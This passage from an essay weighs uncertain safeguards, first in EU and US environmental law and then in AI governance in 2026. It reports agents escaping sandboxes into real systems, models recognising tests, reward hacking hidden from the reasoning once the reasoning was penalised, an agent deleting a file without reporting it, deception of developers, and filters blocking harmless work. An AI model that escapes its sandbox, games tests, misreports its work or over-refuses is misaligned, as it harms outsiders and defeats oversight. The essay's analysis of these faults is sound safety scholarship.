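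This is the strictest ruling of the group, and it applied to a wind farm that would have cost €80 million, according to the Irish Examiner's *EU’s top court to rule on Tipperary wind farm planning*. Wind power helps limit climate change, so a rule that disregards uncertain safeguards for birds can delay a fairly reliable safeguard for the climate.

As an exception, the directive lets officials approve a harmful project if there is no alternative, there are "imperative reasons of overriding public interest", and they take all the compensatory measures needed to protect the wider network. The Dutch meadows and the Irish forest plan could have counted as compensatory measures. Under the strict rule, a government must therefore often admit the damage and justify it, instead of claiming that future improvements cancel it out.

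Developers may also have to wait for work that only the state can do. William Fry's *European Court Issues Key Ruling on AA and AA Screening* (2026) reports that on July 16, 2026, the Court held that officials can't validly assess a project's effect on a protected bird area until the authorities have adopted conservation objectives for that area. One of the cases began with what McCann FitzGerald's *No Objectives, No Assessment* calls "modest amendments" to an Irish wind farm. The Court refused to limit its judgment to future applications.

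### A ski resort without a finished plan

American environmental law can be much more permissive. In 1984 the US Forest Service decided to allow a ski resort with 16 lifts on Sandy Butte, a mountain above the unspoiled Methow Valley in Washington State. In its impact statement, the agency predicted little harm from the ski slopes themselves but more from the houses and businesses that would follow. Smoke from wood stoves and fireplaces would pollute the valley's air, and construction would disturb the winter range of the state's largest migratory deer herd. The Forest Service thought the herd might shrink by 15 percent, while the state's game department feared a loss of more than half.

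Most of the proposed remedies depended on others, such as the county, which could limit the number of wood stoves or restrict building on land the deer used. An appeals court ruled that the Forest Service couldn't rely on measures that nobody had yet developed or tested. The court required a complete mitigation plan before the agency issued any permit, and a "worst case analysis" if the agency couldn't predict the effect on the deer.

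In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected both requirements. Under NEPA, an agency must discuss possible mitigations in reasonable detail, because a harm that can be prevented cheaply is less serious than one that can't, but it doesn't have to adopt a plan or get a promise that others will act. The Court said NEPA prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise" decisions. The Forest Service could legally have approved the resort even if it expected the whole herd to disappear, as long as it had studied and disclosed the loss.

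The Court thought it would be strange if the Forest Service could do nothing until the county had reached a decision. That is a fair point about the division of power between governments, but it leaves the deer like Slice's patient, who suffers if the surgeon cuts and nobody stitches the wound. Disclosure mainly helps by warning the people who could act. The county learned what the resort would probably do to its air and deer while it still had time to pass rules.

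The Court's objection to worst-case analysis also bears on debates about catastrophic risk. Federal officials had dropped the requirement to analyze worst cases in 1986, after critics complained that anyone can make a worst case worse by adding another misfortune. They instead required a summary of the credible scientific evidence, including evidence about unlikely but severe harms. This rule keeps out idle speculation, but it works badly for a new technology whose worst effects nobody has studied.

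### The same safeguard under each rule

Suppose a company wants to build a factory that would pollute a protected river. A filter now in development has an 80 percent chance of working within five years.

| Rule | What officials must do | Whether they may approve the factory now |
|---|---|---|
| No credit for uncertain fixes (Habitats Directive) | Assess the factory as if the filter won't arrive | Only under an exception |
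| Credit if officials also study failure (*New York v. NRC*) | Study the 20 percent chance that the filter fails, and the damage if it does | Yes |
| Disclosure only (*Robertson*) | Describe the filter and how much it might help | Yes, even if nobody has promised to install it |

The two American rules are compatible, since both come from NEPA. The Forest Service had written a full impact statement, and the dispute was over how much it had to settle in advance. The NRC had not written one, citing its confidence in a future repository. Under NEPA, then, officials can approve a project whose safeguard may never be put in place, but they can't cite that safeguard as a reason not to study the harm.

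Giving no credit for a planned safeguard makes the most sense when the harm is hard to reverse and the applicant can provide the safeguard. One of the Irish companies owned the forest and could have begun managing it for harriers years before applying. A California power company couldn't provide the safeguard itself, because only the federal government could approve a way to dispose of the waste. In such cases, a strict rule bans the project until someone else acts, who may have no reason to hurry.

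Officials can avoid some of these drawbacks by approving a project in stages. The Forest Service's permit didn't allow the developer to start building. The developer first had to submit a detailed plan for a further environmental review. For some projects approved under the EU exception, Dutch law similarly required compensation to have achieved its result by the time the damage occurred, unless the developer could show that this wasn't necessary to protect the network. Such conditions let a company start planning while a safeguard is still uncertain, without making the people or wildlife at risk depend on the company's forecast. But the conditions protect them only if officials are willing to stop a project on which the company has already spent a great deal of money.

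## AI systems in use: which faults were fixed, and how fast

Officials who approve a project usually have to guess whether a promised safeguard will arrive. With AI, people can already check some of these guesses, because companies and outside testers have measured the same faults in successive models. Most of the measurements come from the second half of 2026, so they show how quickly developers can reduce a fault, but not whether the improvement lasts.

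### Agents that left their test environments

Developers test what an AI model could do for a hacker by running it as an *agent*, a system that carries out a task over many steps by itself. They normally do this in a *sandbox*, an isolated set of computers that the agent shouldn't be able to leave. In 2026 several agents got into real computers outside the tests.

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test environment through a previously unknown flaw and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's rival Anthropic responded by searching its own records. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorized access to another organization's systems.

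The response was fast, but the search was incomplete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed some runs that also had internet access. In August the company found a fourth incident among them, about seven months after it happened in January. By then the company was selling much newer models. In all four cases, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given Claude access.

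Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. AI made this possible, since a person spending one minute on each would have needed more than 75 years of full-time work.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It deliberately gave the model internet access, as a real attacker would have. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond its task in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations.

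Anthropic's own checks had given little warning. When it launched Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that an automated assessment had found a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to an earlier model's. This supports Barnett's argument that realistic conditions reveal faults that laboratory tests miss. But a more realistic test revealed this fault without a public release. That test also affected people who had not agreed to take part.

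AISI published its report on August 4 and paused its most dangerous cyber tests. By October 1, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it had tightened control of internet access, started monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. It then resumed most of its testing, with some work still to do.

Those changes made the tests safer but didn't change how the models behave. Anthropic seems to have made progress on behavior too. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that in tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios. The figure was 3.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, and 3.1 percent for Mythos 5.2, released in November.

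Opus 5.5 appeared seven weeks after AISI's report. Anthropic may have started work on the problem earlier, so the incident didn't necessarily cause the improvement. Still, the violation rate fell by about 92 percent within months, much faster than with any of the historical remedies. As with road deaths, the total also depends on the amount of use. If agents did 13 times as much work, a rate of 3.1 percent would produce slightly more violations than 39 percent did before.

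### Whether the models recognized the test

The newer model also recognized more often that it might be in a test, which makes the improvement harder to interpret. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes tests in which a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96 percent of cases.

Anthropic used a narrower measure. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts from a behaviour audit, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had affected a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

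How much test awareness matters here depends on how often it affected Mythos 5.2's choices. Suppose it did so in 43 percent of the sandbox scenarios, and the model always behaved well in those. All the violations would then come from the other 57 percent, at a rate of 5.4 percent, which is still far below 39 percent. If the model instead behaved well in 96 percent of scenarios only because it suspected a test, the same overall result would mean violations in 78 percent of the rest.

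The second assumption is extreme, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without changing what it does. The two percentages also come from different tests, and earlier models recognized some tests too, so those models' true rates may also be higher than measured. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. Without such an estimate, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement would remain in ordinary use.

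### A penalty that made cheating harder to see

Developers train a model partly by rewarding it for passing tests. The model may learn to pass the tests without doing the task, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so people can often catch a hack by reading that reasoning.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for such shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent, but signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent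 by the end.

If the signs of hacking are a good guide to the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks mentioned in the reasoning fell only from about 89 to 80, while unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46. Someone who counted only suspicious words would have thought that Google had solved more than half of the problem.

This was one small run and not part of any model that Google sells. But in a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of the model's hacks stayed about as frequent as before. Google treats the result as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

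The self-remedy claim assumes that pressure to reduce a harm will reduce it. Here the pressure reduced the evidence of the harm, and researchers noticed only because they could also examine the solutions. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, told the podcast host Wiblin that reading models' reasoning will probably remain useful for another four or five years, which is longer than many people expect. But AISI has found that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are already weakening.

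### The same fault at different companies

On December 1, 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched a public comparison of reward hacking in AI models. The test puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

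The exact figure of 0.8 percent means little because it may represent only a few runs. Flash is Google's line of faster, cheaper models, so this doesn't compare each company's best. But the gap is far too large to be chance. In the terms used for seat belts, a remedy for most of this cheating now works but isn't in general use.

Customers have a good reason to avoid a model that cheats, because they pay for work it hasn't done, but they may not notice the cheating. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report this. The person who gave the instruction would have seen only that there was more space.

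A new model can also improve in one respect and get worse in another. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, it had better results than Opus 5 in long conversations about biological weapons, but worse results in conversations about tracking people and about influence operations, which are covert campaigns to change opinions. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without its usual extra safeguards, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other in the comparison. Anthropic also found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often followed instructions to state things it knew to be false.

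Claude Fable, the version of Mythos that Anthropic sells to the general public, has filters that block risky requests about biology and hacking. The filters also blocked some harmless work, which annoyed customers, and Anthropic quickly reduced the problem. Pogorelec reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 percent fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, while Anthropic considers the newer version's protection just as strong.

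This is roughly what Nielsen's idea of market-supplied safety would predict, because customers complain when a filter blocks their work, while people tracked with an AI model are seldom customers themselves. But a few results from one company can't show that commercial pressure was the cause. The improvement on biological weapons also fits the pattern less well, because most of the possible victims aren't customers. A company has other reasons to prevent a disaster on that scale, including its reputation and the law.

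### Software flaws: more found than repaired

AI has become very good at finding software flaws that hackers could exploit. Pogorelec reports that in one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6 percent of 1,829 previously published flaws, compared with 81.3 percent for Opus 5.5. Whether this makes anyone safer depends on who fixes the flaws and how soon.

Language models have helped some companies find and fix many software flaws. An engineer at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, said that each round of work with Claude had left fewer and subtler bugs to find, although Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the rate of discovery. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed that many in October alone, more than in any previous full year, and attributes the volume to language models.

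Other software makers have not kept up. Anthropic keeps a public list of flaws that its AI has found in other people's software. In a critical review of the list, the security company VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers (Infosecurity Magazine, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, 2026). About 4 percent were therefore marked as fixed. The true share may be higher, since some reports were probably recent and maintainers may have repaired flaws without anyone updating the list.

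Microsoft employs thousands of engineers and could lose customers after an attack. Much of the world's shared software depends on a few volunteers, who earn nothing from it and may receive more reports than they can read. These volunteers have to check that each flaw is real, write a repair and make sure it doesn't break anything else. AI can help with this work, but someone still has to approve the repair, and users have to install it.

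Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 security flaws had been recorded by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers use has stayed near 1.4 percent.

Because the share has held steady, the number of flaws attackers use has also doubled, from fewer than 700 to about 1,400. It could rise further, since attackers have had little time to use the newest ones. But most of these flaws were in the software before AI found them. The list is longer partly because defenders now know about dangers they used to miss, and the count alone can't show whether computer users are safer than they were a year ago.

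### Cryptography: a remedy that existed before the harm

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, and their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) doesn't name the algorithms or disclose the methods. The companies don't consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public. Britain's cybersecurity agency has confirmed that the discovery is valid and concerns algorithms now in use, but it also sees no immediate threat, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026).

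A replacement was already available, because the weaknesses don't affect the newer US standards for *post-quantum cryptography*. Mathematicians designed these to resist quantum computers, which could break much of today's encryption if they were large enough, though nobody has built one that large. The US standards agency NIST asked for designs in 2016 and published the first finished standards in August 2024, more than two years before the announcement.

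So people can prepare a remedy before a harm arrives, which the statistical studies seldom found. But this is weak support for the self-remedy claim, because a government agency organized the work in response to a forecast about a different machine, not in response to the harm.

The remedy also isn't widely used. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish switching to the new standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than they first intended. On December 2 the US National Security Agency urged the country's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch. Hospitals and factories with old equipment will probably take much longer. In 2022 the US government had set a target of 2035 for its own systems, which made sense if the danger depended on building a quantum computer.

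AI may have brought the danger forward by years without equally speeding up the replacement of old equipment. Some of the harm could also be irreversible. If the weaknesses let someone read encrypted messages, switching to a new standard won't protect messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded.

### AI as a safety researcher

Andreessen and others expect AI to fix its own faults. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), provide the best evidence so far that it can. They had AI agents at Anthropic work on ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten in small models with published weights, and their best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

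The agents had an important advantage because people had already identified each fault and worked out how to measure it. An agent can try many methods and keep the ones that improve the score, but it can't do this for a fault that nobody has described. A better score isn't always a real improvement, as Google's accidental penalty shows. Methods that work on small models may also fail on the largest ones.

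Choosing what to work on is harder. Baig, Joren and Benton's *TASTE* (2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two proposals for safety research, using 92 pairs that experts had judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people and 50 percent for guessing. Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (2026). Two scored close to 50 percent and one below it.

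With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed could easily score anywhere from 40 to 60 percent, so the results don't show that newer models are worse at this. But they also give no sign that models are getting closer to human performance, although the models improved greatly at other work in the same months.

Other evaluations have found a similar gap between work that is easy to check and work that requires judgment. METR (2026), which measures what AI systems can do, rated Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable results, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's finding that in biology the model still shows "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overestimating how original a small change to existing work is.

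In biology, the models' poor judgment also protects people. Anthropic cites similar failures as a reason Opus 5.5 can't replace the rare experts needed to make a new kind of biological weapon. If developers correct this weakness, the models may become much better at safety research, but one of the current barriers to misuse may also disappear.

AI also speeds up the work that creates new faults. Mowshowitz cites METR's estimate that AI has made AI research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast. Google, however, reports no significant overall acceleration of its own research. As in the growth models, faster progress reduces the danger only if safeguards speed up enough to compensate. The automated researchers may well help with known faults, but there is little evidence yet that they speed up the discovery of unknown ones.

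### Which faults people fix quickly

| Fault | Who is likely to notice | Who bears most of the cost | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters that block harmless work | Customers, at once | Customers and the seller | Far fewer blocks in the next version |
| Agents that use access from outside a sandbox | Testers, sometimes months later | Outsiders, and the seller after disclosure | A fall of about 92 percent in one test |
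| Flaws in a large company's software | The company and outside researchers | Its customers, and then the company | Record numbers of repairs at Microsoft |
| Flaws in software that volunteers maintain | Researchers with AI tools | Anyone who uses the software | Thousands of reports and few confirmed repairs |
| Cheating that a model's reasoning doesn't mention | Researchers who also check the results | Users and outsiders | An increase in one training run |
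| Weak cryptography | Specialists, and now AI companies | Everyone who relies on it | New standards ready, but not in general use |

Companies fixed faults fastest when they could see and measure them and expected to lose money or reputation by leaving them alone. The sandbox incidents show that this can happen even when the harm doesn't fall on customers. The agents entered computers owned by strangers, but once OpenAI and AISI had published what happened, every leading company had a reason to look for the same problem. Disclosure created some of the pressure that customer complaints create for an ordinary product.

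The AI cases support the self-remedy claim better than most of the historical cases do. A carmaker in 1954 could ignore smog for years, while Anthropic reported its first three incidents within nine days of OpenAI's disclosure. Developers can also retrain a model in weeks.

Developers have much less evidence to work from when a fault looks like good behaviour. A test score can improve because a model has become safer, because it has recognized the test, or because it no longer reveals what it is doing, and only in the first case has the fault been fixed. Like the historical cases, this record omits faults that nobody has found.

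Other repairs are slow because they depend on many people outside the AI company. No AI company can install a patch on every hospital computer or replace the world's cryptography, however quickly its models find the problem. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) reports that AI progress has outpaced several practices for managing its risks, and that risks now appear earlier, while companies are still developing a model. Shah expects that if AI begins to improve itself very quickly, safety research will largely keep up but governance won't.

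## AI and its institutions: how the verdict depends on rules now in force

If governance can't keep up with AI, people will have to rely on existing rules for longer. The same AI model can do very different amounts of good and harm, depending on who may use it, whether its developer can still change it, and who must be told about an accident.

### One model, two products

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released a new model as two products. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5 was for everyone, but an older, less capable model answered when a user asked about certain dangerous topics, which happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Mythos 5 was the same model with some of these safeguards lifted, for a small group of people who defend computer networks or run infrastructure. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes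 a similar arrangement for the November versions, in which organizations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos and everyone else gets Fable.

An invented example shows how much such rules can matter. Suppose 10 in every 10,000 members of the public would use a model to attack other people's computers. Each attacker does 2,000 units of harm, and each honest user gains 1 unit of benefit. A filter would stop 90 percent of the attacks and 5 percent of the honest use. Checking users' identities and purposes would leave one attacker in every 10,000. The table gives the results per 10,000 users.

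| Rule | Benefit | Harm | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone may use the model, without a filter | 9,990 | 20,000 | −10,010 |
| Anyone may use it, with a filter | About 9,490 | 2,000 | About +7,490 |
| Only verified users, without a filter | 9,999 | 2,000 | +7,999 |
| Anyone, without a filter, but hospitals and companies are better defended, so each attacker does harm worth 900 | 9,990 | 9,000 | +990 |

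The model has the same abilities in every row. In the last row, neither the model nor its users change, but other people's precautions make a harmful release mildly beneficial.

The verdict can also change quickly. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic had decided less than three months before the June release that no existing safeguards were good enough for such a model, and let only a handful of organizations use it. A short delay was therefore a real alternative to releasing the model immediately or not at all, though Anthropic itself decided when the safeguards had become good enough.

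### Safeguards for a model that nobody can recall

A company can improve a filter only while it controls the model. The Chinese company Moonshot AI planned to publish the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it had to reduce the danger beforehand. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking-related material from the model's training but kept general coding skills. When British and American government institutes tested the previous model, K3, its safeguards failed to stop it from helping with cyberattacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

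*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports Moonshot's own test of how well its models exploit software flaws. K3 solved 33.3 percent of the tasks and K3.1 Pro solved 81 percent. A version of K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts to its hacking skills solved 90.5 percent. The cuts therefore removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3, probably because most of the skill needed to break software comes with being very good at writing it.

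Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", not to make the model harmless. It reported that a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7 percent on the same test, so attackers could already download a slightly better model. This is a reasonable defence of one release, but it would be a poor rule for the industry, because if every developer were allowed to match the most dangerous model already available, the least careful developer would set the limit for all of them.

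Open weights also have benefits that a hosted model may not. Moonshot argues that open weights let more organizations inspect their own software, including neglected old systems. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, the public download page for the weights, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for an ordinary computer. Most attackers would have to rent servers, and the server companies might notice the misuse if a law or contract gave them a reason to look.

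In October 2026 China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting exports of AI tools that find software flaws. The proposal was still a draft when Moonshot announced its model. If the final rules cover published weights, Moonshot may be unable to publish a similar model next year, even if it is no more dangerous than this one.

### Frameworks that require the safeguard first

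Many AI companies have written rules for themselves about when a model is too dangerous to release. Anthropic published the first of these *safety frameworks*, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. California, New York and the EU have drawn on the frameworks in their laws.

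A framework consists mainly of if-then rules, which require the company to have certain safeguards in place if a model reaches a certain level of ability. Anthropic (2026) gives the example of models that might help people with modest skills and resources make chemical or biological weapons. In May 2025 it began applying stricter safeguards to such models, including *classifiers*, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous ones.

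This is a present-mitigation standard, because a classifier that engineers expect to finish next year doesn't count. But the standard covers only catastrophic harms, so a company can follow its framework and still release a model that does a lot of less severe harm. The frameworks also generally don't require companies to weigh catastrophic harms against the model's benefits.

Anthropic reports that the policy led it to develop better classifiers because it needed them to launch its models. In this case, the pressure for a fix came from holding a product back rather than from releasing it. The Clean Air Act had a similar effect on carmakers, who had to fit better pollution controls before they could sell new cars. Anthropic is judging its own policy, but it adds that some other companies have introduced similar classifiers.

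### A shelved model and a proposed limit

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had planned to release the model in October. In tests, the model was more deceptive than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task.

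Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit for the decision, even though its yearly developer event was close and some users were promising to switch to Anthropic. But Jackson thinks it reckless to let any private company make such decisions, because the next one may give in to the same pressure. A reader replied that only OpenAI can decide not to release what it has made. That is true, but it doesn't answer Jackson, who wants governments to be able to block a release too.

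OpenAI also kept selling the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, and shelving a new model does little to protect people from one already on sale. On the day OpenAI shelved the new model, the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. For example, it had invented identities to deceive software developers. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, though it also attacked targets it had described as real.

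Two months later, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed industry-wide limits on how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people. AI companies would agree on the limits and would have to show adequate safeguards before each increase in capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The proposal extends the idea behind the frameworks to every company, so a careful company wouldn't lose customers to a careless one.

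To enforce such a limit, companies would need a way to measure a model's ability. OpenAI suggests *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), replied that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and would be easy to game. Competitors can also use a safety agreement to do less safety work, as the US government accused carmakers of doing with pollution controls. Outsiders would therefore have to check both the measurements and the safeguards, and no one has yet agreed to the limits.

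### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

A company's promise is also a future mitigation, because it protects people only if the company keeps it. In its original policy, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied a pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic dropped that commitment on February 24, 2026, after it had been in place for 29 months.

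Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if it paused alone, less careful companies would take the lead, and it would lose much of its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who said it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The thresholds had also proved hard to apply. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that it was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments to act, but governments moved slowly. No single company could put in place some of the safeguards for more advanced models. A report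 by the research organization RAND described the strongest level of protection against theft by state hackers as "currently not possible".

Williams and Freund also note that Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could force the company to pause.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. It also promised to publish a list of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. If a competitor adopts a more effective safeguard, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, as long as the cost is similar.

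Williams and Freund at first viewed the change rather negatively. A pause would have been a credible sign of danger and might have led governments to act, whereas a report that calls the risk unacceptable but defends the release will attract much less attention. Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its reports, and it requires outside review only in narrow circumstances. Other companies might copy the weaker commitments but not the reports. And if only regulation can solve the problem of competition, Williams and Freund argue, Anthropic should campaign harder for it. They later came to view the change more positively, because they think honesty about what a company will do is better than a promise it won't keep.

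The promise was always weaker than many people thought. A footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards in an extreme emergency, and the second version of the policy widened this exception to cover a competitor that was about to reach a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The old policy started with strict requirements for future models, which Anthropic could relax if others were careless. The new one starts with looser requirements, which Anthropic tightens if others do or if it has a clear lead. The difference matters most when nobody knows what competitors are doing, because Anthropic then keeps the requirements it started with.

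Estlund's view of Professor Procrastinate fits this case well. If Anthropic wasn't going to pause, it was right to stop implying that it would, but people can still blame it for being unwilling to pause. Anyone who counted the pause as a safeguard in 2024 was forecasting how a company would behave under competition. The new policy may not last either, since Anthropic had revised it three more times by the end of May.

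### What governments can do now and what they have proposed

AI companies can quickly change their own policies, but not the laws that bind them. The European Commission gained powers over general-purpose AI models on August 2, 2026, two years after the EU's AI Act came into force. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026) explains that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

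The Commission may soon test these powers. On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to formally investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps that month, because their agents had left test environments and entered other organizations' systems. But some lawyers doubt that the law covers such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

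The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. An agent that escapes from a simulation ends up in the real world, although its developer didn't mean to test it there, so there are arguments both for and against applying the exemption. If it does apply, the Commission will have strong powers over models on the market and much weaker ones over the tests in which several of the worst incidents of 2026 happened.

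Australia had no comparable powers in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, its public health insurance system. The government didn't learn of the breach until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". By November the government was planning tougher rules.

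This response fits the self-remedy claim, since a harm led to pressure for a law. But officials couldn't respond to a breach they didn't know about, and OpenAI had little to gain from telling them. The delay of about three months did little damage because the breach was small. If the agent had altered patients' records, doctors might have relied on them all winter. Many other remedies depend on a modest duty to report accidents promptly.

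On November 30 British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed an international AI agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which Britain will promote when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes an agreement covering human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Burnham wants these principles to come before a British AI law, so if the talks fail, Britain may have neither an agreement nor a law for some time.

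The formula for the expected-mitigation standard gives a rough idea of how much to count on such a proposal. Suppose the compact has a 50 percent chance of leading, after three years, to rules that countries enforce. Someone looking five years ahead could count only 20 percent of their benefit. AI changes so quickly that it is hard to justify looking much further ahead.

### Who gains

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared a manifesto that warns of extinction, Andreessen's manifesto, and one by critics of AI's present harms. They argue that all three schools of thought treat AI's course as largely fixed, which leaves people with extreme choices such as central control or no regulation. Three texts can't represent everyone in the debate, but the criticism fairly applies to anyone who calls AI good or bad without mentioning the rules around it.

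The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson make a similar point about prosperity in *Power and Progress* (2023). They argue that workers do not automatically share the gains when a technology raises productivity. Better ploughs and mills in medieval Europe did little for the peasants, because lords and the Church took most of the extra output. The cotton gin, which separated cotton fibres from seeds, made plantations more profitable and led to the spread of slavery across the American South. In Britain, textile factories made their owners rich, but workers' incomes hardly rose for most of a century and their hours grew longer.

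An accelerationist can reply that industrial workers' descendants became far richer than any medieval peasant. Acemoglu and Johnson agree, but they attribute this largely to trade unions, wider voting rights and inventions that created new tasks for workers. As with the catalytic converter, people had to fight for the remedy. Acemoglu and Johnson want governments to encourage AI that makes workers more useful, partly by ending tax rules that favour spending on machines over wages.

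This argument concerns who gets the benefits, so it applies even to an AI system that never has an accident. Under institutions that share the gains widely, someone whose job disappears may get a better one or a generous income. Under weaker institutions, the same system could leave that person worse off while total income rises, and the change could still pass the Kaldor–Hicks test.

### Whether slow adoption gives people time

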